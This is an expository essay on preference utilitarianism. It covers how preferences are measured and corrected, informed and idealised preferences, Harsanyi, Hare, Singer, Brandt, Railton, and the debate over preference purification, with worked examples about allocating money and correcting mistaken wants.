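# Preference utilitarianism: which preferences count, whose they are, and what weight special relationships get

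## What preference utilitarianism says and what it leaves to be decided

Preference utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects, where nobody's preferences count for more because of whose they are. Like other utilitarian theories, it judges acts by the good they do for everybody together. Earlier utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century to Henry Sidgwick in the late nineteenth, measured that good in pleasure and pain. The preference version took shape in the twentieth century, mainly in the work of the economist John Harsanyi and the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare's student Peter Singer then brought it to a much wider public.

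### Preferences, satisfaction and utility

A preference is a person's ranking of one state of affairs above another. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi distinguishes it from a desire, which is an attitude towards a single thing, though everyday speech treats the two as the same. His example is Jack, a heavy smoker who decides after much soul-searching that he should quit and seeks medical help, but keeps smoking. Jack's desire to smoke is stronger in the sense that it wins when he feels the urge, and perhaps in the sense that he feels it more keenly. But the desire he would choose to have fulfilled is the desire to quit, and only this choice gives his preference. A utilitarian needs to know people's priorities, which even a complete list of their desires leaves out.

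A preference is satisfied when the world matches it, whether or not the person ever finds out. If a woman wants her husband to be faithful and he isn't, her preference is unsatisfied even if she dies happily deceived. This is different from a feeling of satisfaction. Harsanyi also uses "satisfaction" for a person's general feeling about her life as a whole, and he claims that measuring this feeling would be exactly equivalent to measuring how far her actual preferences are satisfied. That can't be right for anyone who, like the deceived wife, has false beliefs about her own life. His improved version of the measure requires the person to be well informed about the relevant facts, which more or less concedes that the two measures can differ.

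A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If she prefers tea to coffee, tea gets the higher number because she prefers it, not the other way round. Her preferences have to be consistent, so someone who ranks A over B, B over C and C over A has no utility function. A ranking fixes only the order of the numbers. If all we know is how Mary ranks three holidays, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences as well as 300, 2 and 1 do.

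Theorists measure how strong a person's preferences are by looking at choices between gambles. In an example from a 1977 paper by Harsanyi, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Mr X pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. If he is choosing sensibly, winning must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing the $5, even though the prize is only 200 times the stake. Perhaps he badly needs a deposit for a car. This method puts Mr X's preferences on a scale, but it doesn't show how a unit on his scale compares with a unit on anyone else's.

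### A claim about the good and a claim about the right

Preference utilitarianism joins two claims, and it is quite possible to accept one and reject the other. The claim about a person's good is that her life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. The claim about right action is that we should do whatever produces the most satisfaction over everyone, counted impartially. If an act *a* gives the *n* people it affects the utilities *u*₁(*a*) to *u*ₙ(*a*), the right act is the one with the largest total:

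W(*a*) = *u*₁(*a*) + *u*₂(*a*) + … + *u*ₙ(*a*)

The impartiality is in what the formula leaves out. No term carries a multiplier for being my child, or for being me.

Sen and Williams divide the claim about right action further, into the claim that we choose acts by the states of affairs they lead to and the claim that we rank those states by adding up people's well-being. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. Suppose one policy gives two people well-being levels of 10 and 2, and another gives them 6 and 5. Adding favours the first policy, by 12 to 11. A person who fully agrees with the preference utilitarian about what makes each life go well, but thinks the worst-off should come first, will pick the second. Classical utilitarians keep the adding but count pleasure instead of satisfied preferences.

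Sen and Williams themselves object that adding up utilities loses sight of persons. Once utilitarians have recorded someone's utility, they argue, they have no further direct interest in her, much as someone studying national petrol consumption has no interest in individual tanks. The arguments for counting preferences rather than pleasure don't answer this objection, which applies equally to a sum of pleasures.

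### Why some utilitarians gave up pleasure

In *Practical Ethics*, Singer describes the classical view, on which an act is right if it produces more happiness, minus suffering, for everyone affected than any alternative would. Economists moved away from happiness partly because people's choices are easier to observe. They also wanted to abandon the old psychological theory that people do everything for the sake of pleasure.

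Harsanyi has a more philosophical argument. People want actual money, success, love and respect, not a fool's paradise, even one they could never tell from the real thing. The two lives feel the same from the inside, so a measure of happiness can't distinguish them. He adds that living on false beliefs is dangerous because it leads to bad decisions. That is true, but a defender of happiness can say it too, and can use it to explain why we dislike illusions. The argument therefore depends on the case where the illusion is perfect and has no bad consequences. I take it Harsanyi would say that most people still want the real thing in that case.

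His other main argument is that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, and any enjoyment the parents may get is secondary. If people did everything for the sake of their own happiness, no act would be truly altruistic, which Harsanyi finds absurd. Even our pleasures often depend on what we already wanted. A fan enjoys his team's victory because he wanted that team to win.

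These are good arguments against a theory of motivation, but they are weaker against the view that happiness is what makes a life go well, because someone who holds that view can agree that people aim at other things. To get from "people want more than happiness" to "people's good includes more than happiness", Harsanyi needs a premise linking what is good for a person to what that person wants. The example of the parents also raises the question of whether, if a mother wants her son to flourish and he does, that is good for her or only for him.

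In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) guesses that in practice his own selfish preferences agree with his happiness about 90% of the time. The exceptions he lists include people who would refuse to enter a machine that gives them bliss, and a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. These cases favour preference utilitarianism, but others seem to count against it. An addict may crave a drug he no longer enjoys, and we can at least imagine a pig whose one overriding desire is to be tortured. Tomasik replies that the addict usually wishes he didn't have the craving, so a preference utilitarian can appeal to his preferences about his own preferences. The pig has no such wish, so this reply doesn't resolve its case.

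### Preference autonomy

In the 1977 paper, Harsanyi calls the missing premise the principle of preference autonomy. He means that the ultimate test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. He is arguing partly against the philosopher G. E. Moore, who measured the good by mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those involved in friendship or the appreciation of art. Harsanyi replies that people also want things other than such states, and that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they shouldn't.

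Harsanyi reports that Freud, in his last and very painful illness, refused strong painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. If only pleasure and pain count, his doctors had a strong case for overruling him, but under preference autonomy they had none, as long as the refusal was his considered judgement.

Harsanyi accepts that a person can want something that is bad for him, but takes this to mean that the want conflicts with the person's own preferences at some deeper level. This interpretation allows the principle to include informed preferences, the ones a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them.

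T. M. Scanlon objects to Harsanyi that we want friends because friendship is good for us, so our wanting them can't be what makes it good. Harsanyi answers by imagining solitary creatures who have no desire for company and couldn't enjoy it. Friendship would have no intrinsic value for them, even if they understood how useful allies can be. This shows that what is good for a creature depends on what the creature is like. It doesn't quite show that the good depends on what the creature wants, because these creatures also lack the capacity to enjoy company, so Scanlon could accept the example and keep his view.

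### Hare and Singer

Preference autonomy covers one person at a time, so the claim about right action also needs a reason to count everybody equally. Hare thought he could find one in the logic of moral language. In his contribution to Sen and Williams's collection, he argues that making a moral judgement means prescribing something for every situation just like this one, whichever position one occupies in it. So I have to ask what I would want done if I were in each person's place in turn, with that person's desires instead of my own.

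Say I want to play loud music and my neighbour wants to sleep. In my own place I want the music with strength 3; in hers I would want quiet with strength 5. Taking both places seriously, I prescribe quiet. Repeat this over everyone affected and the result is a policy of satisfying desires as far as possible, with equal weight for equal desires. (Hare means the desires people would have if fully informed and unconfused. Harsanyi reached a similar sum by a different route, a theorem about rational choice.)

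Hare's method counts a person's moral ideals as desires, with no extra weight for being ideals or for being correct. Hare acknowledges that this implies that a Nazi whose wish to be rid of Jews was intense enough to outweigh all the suffering it caused ought to get what he wants. He replies that no actual Nazi had desires anything like that strong, and that our ordinary moral reactions, which belong to a separate everyday level of moral thinking, were never meant for such far-fetched cases. Many readers will feel that the Nazi's wish should have counted for nothing from the start.

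Singer adopted much of this. *Practical Ethics* (1980) starts from the requirement that we give other people's interests the same weight as our own. Its earlier editions understood interests largely as preferences and extended the requirement to animals, since any creature that can suffer has at least a preference not to. On this view, killing someone who has plans is especially serious because it thwarts so many of their central preferences.

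Singer no longer holds the view. In the preface to the third edition, Singer (2011) writes that he has lost confidence in a position "based solely on preference utilitarianism" on the questions of whether creating a new being can make up for killing a similar one and how large a population should be. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) then defended hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that pleasure and pain are what count, in *The point of view of the universe*. In an interview on Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*, Singer dates the change to the early 2010s and gives two reasons. He had come to believe in objective reasons in ethics, which Hare's account did not allow for. He had also accepted Sidgwick's argument that once we talk about what people would prefer if they were rational, we have to ask which things there is reason to prefer, and Sidgwick's answer was happiness.

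How much Sidgwick's argument damages preference utilitarianism depends on what "rational" means. If being rational requires only getting the facts right and thinking calmly, a preference utilitarian can correct Jack's or anyone else's preferences without judging what they ultimately care about. If it also requires having sensible aims, the theory already relies on some standard other than preference.

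### One decision, five open questions

Suppose Anna has $5,000 to give away. Her son Leo is ill. The hospital offers a good drug, but he distrusts it and will refuse it whatever she does. He wants a private clinic's treatment, which helps much less than he believes. The money could pay for either that treatment or an operation for a stranger. Should she pay for Leo's treatment?

Anna cannot reach a verdict using preference utilitarianism until she decides five things: which version of Leo's preference to use, which preferences to count, how much weight to give different people, how to count concern for others, and whether she may favour her own son.

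In an invented example, Leo wants the treatment with strength 9, but would want it with strength only 4 if he knew how little it does. The stranger wants his operation with strength 6. If we count only informed preferences about each person's own life, weigh them equally on a common scale, and give no weight to concern for others and no extra weight to special relationships, the stranger's operation takes priority by 6 to 4. We can then change one of these assumptions at a time.

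| What Anna changes | Leo's treatment | Stranger's operation | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | Stranger |
| Version: she uses Leo's preference as it stands | 9 | 6 | Leo |
| Which preferences: she also counts Leo's wish, of strength 3, that her money never go to outsiders | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 | Leo |
| Weights: a different conversion between their scales halves the stranger's gain | 4 | 3 | Leo |
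| Concern: her own utility rises by 0.75 for each unit Leo gains | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 | Leo |
| Favouring her own: she counts Leo's gain double | 8 | 6 | Leo |

Counting Anna's concern helps Leo only if nobody loves the stranger. If the stranger has a mother who cares about him as much as Anna cares about Leo, the total on his side rises to 10.5, and he gets the money instead of Leo.

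## Correcting preferences that rest on mistakes

Leo's wish for the clinic's treatment counted at 9 before Anna allowed for how little the treatment does, and at 4 afterward. Harsanyi and Hare would both use the 4. Leo wants to get better but is wrong about what will make him better, so Anna can correct the false belief without changing his aim. This is the smallest possible correction, and it works well in simple cases.

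### Repairing the facts

Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Drug A is the best treatment, but Ron prefers drug B because he thinks it is the best, although it would do very little against his type of pneumonia. His choices and statements show an actual preference for B, but his informed preference is for A, the drug he would want if he knew the medical facts. An actual preference that conflicts with the informed one is a mistaken preference. Harsanyi thinks that, in ethics, a person's utility function should represent their informed preferences.

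Correcting factual mistakes can change only part of what a preference rests on. A woman who prefers one concert to another makes assumptions about the music, the ticket price and whether her friends will be there, and any of these can be false. But how much she cares about music compared with friends depends on her own drives and attitudes. For Harsanyi, once she knows the facts, those drives determine her preference, and nobody can prove to her by reasoning that she ought to care less about her friends.

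Harsanyi suggests two sources of evidence for what a person would prefer if he knew more. One is the person's other preferences. Ron wants to recover, and A does this better with no real drawback, so we can be fairly confident that he would want A if he knew. The other is what knowledgeable people want. If most people who have tried something value it highly, a man with no interest in it would probably value it too if he knew more. This second kind of evidence is much weaker, because the man may never come to share the majority's tastes, whereas Ron already wants to recover.

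None of this settles what anyone may do to Ron. Harsanyi would allow force only to stop people from doing themselves "utterly intolerable" damage or seriously harming innocent bystanders. He more readily accepts refusing to help, so people need not buy an alcoholic another drink, even though they may not forcibly stop him from drinking.

### The addict's own judgement

Addiction is harder, because the addict may have all his facts right. He may know that the drug weakens his control over his life and could ruin his health, work and family, but also that he enjoys it and that withdrawal will be miserable. Harsanyi defers to what the addict himself concludes after careful thought. If he concludes that he would be better off without the drug, then quitting is his informed preference, as it is for Jack the smoker. If he concludes that he would be better off carrying on, Harsanyi accepts that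 too, and expects most dying patients who depend on painkillers to decide that way.

This is a consultation rather than a verdict because either answer would be accepted. But it depends heavily on what counts as "careful" reflection, since craving can distort a man's thinking as well as his behaviour. An addict might reflect sincerely during withdrawal and again a month later, and reach different answers. In his 1977 paper, Harsanyi asks for the state of mind most conducive to rational choice, which presumably excludes withdrawal, but someone still has to decide which state that is.

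Harsanyi also excludes preferences he calls spurious. Some come from compulsion, as with a neurotic who washes his hands many times a day. Others come from self-deception, as when people pretend to like what is fashionable and may end up convincing themselves. The hand-washer is easy to deal with if he wishes he could stop. If he doesn't, Harsanyi has only the rule of thumb that the more pointless and incomprehensible behaviour seems, the more likely a psychological disturbance is to have caused it. He applies this rule to the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass.

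A man who wants only to count blades of grass may know everything there is to know about grass. If other people find his preference incomprehensible, that is a sensible reason to look for an illness. But if nobody finds one, it is not a good reason to discount his preference, because it shows only that other people can't see the point of it.

### Brandt's test and the trouble with vividness

The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person confronts the desire with the relevant information, repeatedly and as vividly as possible, and the desire counts as rational if it survives, whatever the person concludes about it. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that this information includes accepted science, publicly accessible evidence and logic, and that Brandt meant the reflection to be value-free.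 Loeb (1995) groups the test with Peter Railton's theory, which holds that a person's good is what a fully informed version of him would want him to want.

Brandt's test can rule out preferences that correcting false beliefs would leave in place. In Harsanyi's example of how we pick up attitudes by association, a man who suffered under a bad teacher dislikes a stranger years later because the stranger has the same accent. The man believes nothing false about the stranger and may have no idea where the dislike comes from, but it might fade if he kept reminding himself that the stranger is not the teacher.

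Brandt saw that the same treatment could conceivably weaken almost any learned liking, including a fondness for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that this distinction fails, because we can only conceive of what would happen in a procedure nobody has carried out. That seems too quick, since a glass that would break if dropped differs from one that could conceivably break, even while both sit on the shelf. The practical worry is stronger, because we can find out about glasses by dropping a few, but it is much less clear how to find out which affections would survive.

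Harsanyi again uses the example of addicts, objecting that a craving passes Brandt's test if it survives all that exposure, even when the addict is convinced that he would be better off without it. Harsanyi sees no reason for the addict to let an arbitrary procedure decide the matter when he could try medication, hypnosis or behaviour therapy. Brandt could reply that the desire to quit may survive too, and that passing the test doesn't give a desire priority. But the addict needs to know which desire should come first, and he still wouldn't know that if both were rational.

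Velleman objects that a person can represent the same fact in different ways, and that the choice can change which desires survive. Suppose a woman wants to climb a mountain where one climber in fifty dies. She could dwell on the forty-nine who come home, or she could watch film of someone falling. Both representations are accurate, and both can be vivid, but she still wants to go after the first and not after the second. Showing her both helps only if someone first chooses the order, proportions and medium, and no further fact about the mountain can settle those choices.

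*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which the psychologists Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. All of them knew what an apple and a Mars bar were like. The usual explanation is that hungry people picture the relief of hunger more vividly. It's hard to see why either level of vividness would be the ideal one.

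### Wanting less because there is less to be had

Some preferences look wrong even though the person has made no mistake of fact and shows no compulsion. Jon Elster illustrated the problem with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and stops wanting them. Amartya Sen worried about people in lasting poverty who have learned to want very little.

In an invented example, Rosa left school at nine to work. She is now forty and has little wish to learn to read, although she knows that readers get better jobs and that there is a free class nearby. Her desire to take the class has a strength of 1, but with an ordinary schooling it would have been 8. A planner who counts her desire as 1 will spend the money elsewhere, and will think he should do less for her because she has learned to hope for less.

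A defender of informed preferences can reply that Rosa may be less well informed than she seems. Harsanyi describes a man who drinks coffee every morning because he has always enjoyed it. The man has never compared it with most of the alternatives, so he can't conclude that he would choose coffee if he knew them all. This hardly matters for drinks, but it matters more for reading. Rosa knows that reading is useful but doesn't know what it is like to read, and she could ask people who learned late in life.

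Rosa's options may also need a fuller description. The philosopher James Griffin described a man who dislikes caviar but would love it once he had trained his palate. It would be silly to conclude that caviar would do him good today. Harsanyi replies that the man's informed preferences distinguish between eating caviar with a trained palate and eating it with an untrained one. Similarly, Rosa is choosing between a future in which she reads and enjoys it and one in which she doesn't. She might want the first even though the thought of the class doesn't appeal to her.

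But suppose Rosa knows all this, has talked to the late learners, and still isn't interested. Harsanyi then has to accept her preference. He grants that people with the same information will still want different things because of their temperament, experiences and social influences, and deprivation works through those experiences and influences. One of his qualifications makes the problem worse. He tells us not to expect people to value a benefit they can't take full advantage of, such as great literature for those who lack the education to enjoy it. That is true of a novel given to Rosa tomorrow, but it can't count against her having had an education, because the lack of one is what keeps her from enjoying the novel.

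To discard preferences with bad histories, we would need to know which histories are bad. Harsanyi mentions an engineering student who takes up mathematics as a tool and comes to love it. Circumstances changed what he wanted, but nobody would discard his new preference. To treat Rosa's case differently, a critic has to say that poverty is a bad influence and a mathematics course is a good one. That is surely right, but the judgement doesn't come from Rosa's preferences. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, lists adaptation among the critics' reasons for not relying on actual preferences. The informed version he defends instead requires accurate information and some consistency, and Rosa's preference can meet both conditions. A preference utilitarian can still appeal to other things she wants, such as more money or her daughter's respect,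 if reading would bring them.

### Joe in the cafeteria

In Rosa's case, the correction may not go far enough. Infante and colleagues have a different worry about "preference purification", in which economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. They worry that there may be no underlying preference to reconstruct.

The standard example comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. A cafeteria director knows that customers tend to take whichever food is most prominent on the counter, and she has to put something at the front. Sunstein and Thaler want her to make the customers better off by their own judgment, so she needs to know what each customer would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control.

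Joe chooses whichever food is at the front, the cream cake or the fruit. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the willpower of Gandhi. Would SuperReasoner choose the same food regardless of which was at the front?

The director needs SuperReasoner to have a preference that doesn't depend on which food is at the front, but nothing seems to guarantee that he has one. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose this doesn't settle which is better for him overall. He still feels Joe's pull towards whatever is at the front, and he can follow it without breaking any rule of reasoning, since he isn't claiming that the cake is *better* because it is at the front. If we insisted that a truly rational being must have a fixed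 ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily. We might have no way of discovering that ranking, and it would be hard to call it Joe's real preference. Infante and colleagues conclude that purifiers picture an inner rational agent, with a complete set of preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

They don't deny that people make mistakes. Energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff. Everyone would rather pay less, so this is an error, and Ron's choice of drug is a similar one. In an experiment with coffee mugs by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, by contrast, it is unclear which choice is the mistake. Students who already had a mug put a median value of $7.12 on it when asked about selling, while students choosing between a mug and money put it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational,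 but that doesn't settle whether the first value is too high or the second too low.

The same thing happens with gambles, which is awkward for Harsanyi, who measures the strength of preferences by them. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many take the certain money first and the bigger prize second. Let nothing have utility 0, $500,000 utility 1 and $2,500,000 utility *v*. The two choices then require:

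1 > 0.10*v* + 0.89, so 0.10*v* < 0.11

0.10*v* > 0.11

No value of *v* satisfies both. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had argued for the rules these choices break, made both choices himself. He then redescribed the gambles as a draw from a hundred lottery tickets, reconsidered, and reversed his second choice, saying that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to his changing his mind, but they deny that reflection had to lead him to change the second choice rather than the first.

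Harsanyi never mentions an inner agent, and his treatment of Ron doesn't require one. But Harsanyi needs a utility for each outcome. Joe already has the facts, so giving him more may not produce the missing utility.

### Fumagalli's replies

Fumagalli gives up SuperReasoner at the start because he thinks it untenable to require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He instead requires accurate information and some consistency, in amounts that depend on the person and the choice.

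He then points out that these are conditions on preferences, not on the process that produces them. We can work out that Ron would want drug A without supposing that a better-informed Ron lives inside him. He is right, so the metaphor of an inner rational agent is unnecessary. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) insist in *'On the Econ within'* that there is no general reason to think such agents exist, and a defender of informed preferences can agree. The cafeteria problem remains, because a preference for cake and a preference for fruit could each meet the conditions.

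Fumagalli also argues that people tend to do better when they satisfy well-informed and consistent preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a dollar for each swap and end up where he started, three dollars poorer. That's a good reason to change one of the three preferences, but not a reason to change any particular one. Infante and colleagues add that a person who refuses every exchange avoids this loss without having a consistent ranking. Fumagalli's argument works if "do better" means reaching the person's own goals, as with Ron, but it is circular if "do better" means satisfying informed preferences.

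Fumagalli's best reply borrows a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who don't look for a hidden ranking. They count one option as better for a person only if he never chooses the other when he could have the first, however the choice is presented. If his choices change with the presentation, they give no verdict unless they can show that he misunderstood the options. Suppose one student valued the mug at $3.12 under one presentation and $7.12 under another. She would choose the mug over any amount below $3.12 and the money if it was more than $7.12, however the question was put. Between those amounts, the method gives no verdict. Fumagalli accepts bounds like these.

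Fumagalli mostly sets social sums aside, but a utilitarian can still add up gains given only as ranges, and the result is decisive unless total gains and losses are close. Assume a common scale on which Joe gains somewhere between 3 and 7. If a stranger loses 5, the theory doesn't settle whether the act is right. If ten people like Joe gain and others lose 20 in total, the gain is at least 30, so the act is right whichever end of the range we use.

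Other critics say that observers can't tell which of a person's conflicting preferences is the informed one. Fumagalli answers that most people's preferences are consistent enough to leave a usable core, and that observers have evidence besides choices. Eye-tracking can show whether someone looked at all the options, and factual questions can show whether they understood them. This would help if Joe never saw the fruit, but not if he saw it clearly. Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people tend to revise circular preferences once they notice them. That is better evidence, because people are correcting their own preferences.

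Fumagalli's remaining replies are more defensive. The philosophers Richard Kraut and Daniel Hausman agree with Scanlon that wanting something doesn't make it good for you, however well informed the want is. Fumagalli replies that many cases are uncontested and that rival theories have contested ones too. But Hausman, who treats preferences only as evidence of what is good for people, can agree about the uncontested cases, so they don't favour either side. Fumagalli's stronger point is that we can't judge how good this evidence is without some idea of what is good for people.

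Some critics complain that economists use "preference" sometimes for a pattern of choices and sometimes for a mental attitude. Fumagalli thinks different purposes can call for different conceptions. That is fine for assessing one person at a time, but a utilitarian who counted Joe's choices and Rosa's attitudes would be adding different kinds of things. Johanna Thoma would instead use the more basic desires that deliberation starts from. Fumagalli replies that these desires can also be vague and that reasoning may change them. Both points are fair, but they show only that desires are no easier to work with than preferences.

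### When the correction is the corrector's opinion

A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave contradictory answers to a survey about health risks. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker propose fitting a psychological model to the answers, then replacing the patient's way of weighting probabilities with the one that expected utility theory prescribes. But the questions stated the probabilities, so it's hard to say what false belief this corrects. Infante and colleagues accept tidying the answers into a usable form, which they call regularisation, but they object to the claim that the patient already had the tidied preferences.

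A claim that someone's preference rests on a mistake is suspect when nobody can name the fact the person got wrong. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate may be acting for the child's good, but as Infante and colleagues observe, the child isn't making a mistake, because the chocolate is as nice as she thinks. Harsanyi makes a similar point about Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. An observer might say that Peter has misjudged his talent, how long his interest will last, or his chances of a job. But if the observer says that mathematics is the nobler subject, and Peter doesn't care about nobility, the observer is expressing their own preference.

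It is also a bad sign when the result depends on who does the correcting. Some of this is unavoidable, as Harsanyi concedes, because we work out another person's informed preferences from the best information *we* have, while he, using his own, will find that they match the preferences he already has. When Ron and his doctor disagree in this way, the doctor's judgment should prevail. But if two doctors share all the evidence and still differ about what Ron would want, at least one of them is probably adding views of his own.

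Opinions can also enter before the correction starts. In Bernheim and Rangel's method, the planner decides which features of a situation are irrelevant. This is easy for the position of a cake on a counter, but harder when a man eats cake with friends and fruit when he is alone. A planner who treats the presence of friends as irrelevant has taken a view about what meals are for. So has a programmer whose machine infers preferences from behaviour and classifies one of the two choices as an error.

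If the person is awake and able to think, the simplest check is to tell him the facts and ask again. This only works if the corrector will accept either answer, as Harsanyi does with the addict. A corrector isn't doing this if he treats "I want to quit" as a considered judgement but "I want to carry on" as proof that the addict hasn't thought hard enough. Anna can show Leo the trial results and ask him again. If he accepts what they show about the clinic's treatment and still wants it with strength 9, then the 4 was Anna's figure and not the strength of his informed preference.

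## Asking what an ideally informed self would want

When Ron learns which drug cures pneumonia, one of his beliefs changes but he is otherwise the same. Many preferences depend on far more than one belief, including what it would be like to live in ways the person has never tried, which a leaflet can't convey. Several philosophers have therefore asked what a person would want if she knew everything that bears on her life and could imagine all of it vividly. These are her idealised preferences, but the obvious way of using them gives silly answers.

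### From knowing everything to giving advice

Full information removes the wants that come from lacking it. Suppose Mina has just arrived in Lisbon and wonders whether to buy a map. If her good is whatever she would want for herself if she knew everything, she shouldn't buy one, because someone who knows every street doesn't need a map. By the same reasoning, she wouldn't benefit from lessons, newspapers or medical tests. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton observes that an ideal version of a person would want no more information for himself, though learning more may still be good for the actual person.

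Full information can also add wants that don't suit the person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. That self might love to spend an evening on a hard problem, but the labourer would get very little out of it.

Ron's case avoids both problems because Ron and the better-informed Ron each want to recover. The problems arise when the improvement changes the ignorance, taste or skill that the option's value depends on.

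Railton's repair is to imagine a person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, perfect skill at choosing means to his ends, and knowledge of every fact about his body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton calls this idealized person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want, or to pursue, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual position, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

- Simple version: *x* is good for A if A+ wants *x* for himself.
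- Advice model: *x* is good for A if A+, imagining himself in A's position, would want A to want *x*.

A+ is an ideal adviser. Mina's adviser is fully informed and needs no map, but she would want herself to want one if she were outside the station, knowing only what Mina knows.

### Lonnie's upset stomach

Railton's main example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels wretched. He craves a tall glass of milk, mostly because it is familiar. He can't tell from how he feels that he is also dehydrated, and milk would make both his stomach and the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, his ideally informed self, knows this, as well as how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids and what will happen if Lonnie goes without them. So Lonnie-Plus would want to desire clear liquids instead of milk if he were in Lonnie's place.

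A pharmacist could have achieved the same by telling Lonnie about dehydration, so this case needs only an informed preference. It is interesting for Railton's explanation of why the liquids are good for Lonnie. On his account, they are good because of the facts that lead Lonnie-Plus to form his wish, such as the state of Lonnie's body, his tastes and the drinks available, and not because of the wish itself. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A physicist who knew all the laws and conditions might give a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. She would do so because that is the actual chance, which her judgment doesn't determine.

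If the facts come first, people can discover their good without imagining what an ideally informed self would want. In Railton's continuation of the story, Lonnie drinks the milk, believing it is right for him, and feels worse. He then notices a sign for 7-Up, which is also familiar, drinks several lukewarm bottles over the day, and wakes up much better. After a few more trips like this, he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without ever knowing why. Another traveller, Tad, is equally ill but wants clear liquids from the start, and he recovers his energy while Lonnie is still listless. Railton attributes the difference to how well each man's wants fit his interests.

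For the same reasons, Railton expects people to be better judges of their own interests than outsiders are, other things being equal, and to improve with experience. But he admits that the mechanism is unreliable, and that someone can live out a normal life without recognising some of his most basic interests. Trial and error works well when a bad result comes within the hour, but less well for choosing a career, where a person gets only a few trials and each takes years.

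To use the advice model in the utilitarian sum, we would replace each person's own utility for an outcome with her adviser's utility for that outcome happening to her. Railton's adviser supplies a ranking, and we could infer the strengths of the adviser's preferences from the choices she would make between gambles on the actual person's behalf. Since the sum is about outcomes, it also seems necessary to ask the adviser which outcome she would choose for the person, rather than which desire she would choose to give her. The answers can differ. Suppose a runner trains best when she is desperate to win the marathon, but would hate the fame that came with winning. Her adviser might want her to want victory but hope that she comes second.

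### What the adviser goes by

Shemmer compares an adviser's desires about the actual person to John's desire that his neighbour clean their shared path more often. John's desire shows only what would suit John, and Shemmer asks why the adviser's should be any more revealing. If a man's fully informed self wanted leisure for himself and a life of toil for the actual man, we would suspect malice rather than conclude that toil was good for the actual man. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which is what the model was supposed to define.

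Railton's wording contains most of a reply. The adviser asks what he would want if he had to occupy the actual person's position, so he is choosing a life he would have to live himself. Ordinary self-concern then takes the place of benevolence, and he doesn't need a theory of well-being to want not to be thirsty. The reply is incomplete because, as Railton grants in a footnote, the adviser may be psychologically unable to set aside his present desires, including those about the actual person. Railton treats this as a measurement problem, in which giving someone the information changes what we wanted to measure.

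Shemmer adds that advisers should want for us only what we, or someone we could reasonably trust, could see a justification for wanting. Otherwise an adviser could simply wish a new desire into a person's head, with no link to anything she cared about before, and she would suffer a strange break in her mental life. This requirement allows plenty of advice about means, since evidence could in principle convince a man about to drink petrol that it isn't gin. But it allows much less advice about new experiences. Shemmer imagines a man in the mood for an action film who sees the latest Bond, hates it even though it is a perfectly good action film, and wishes he had seen a drama. His adviser knew this would happen, but could have told him nothing about the film that gave someone in his mood a reason to prefer the drama. Shemmer concludes that the only coherent form of the model can't yield the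 obvious verdict that the drama would have been better for him.

This requirement is too strict for advice. If a friend had been right about the last ten films the man saw, he would have good reason to listen to her even if she couldn't explain her recommendation. Shemmer would object that this assumes a standing desire for pleasure, when the theory was meant to explain pleasure in terms of desires. But most people who buy a cinema ticket want to enjoy the evening, and we can count that as one of their existing preferences without basing a theory on it. Lonnie also ended up wanting clear drinks without any justification.

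### Holding two lives in one mind

The adviser is supposed to know what each of the person's possible lives would be like from the inside. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. One of his examples, which he recalls in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), is a first kiss. A person's first kiss could be with different people at different ages. To compare these possibilities, the adviser has to know what each is like *as a first kiss*, but once she has experienced one, no other kiss can be her first.

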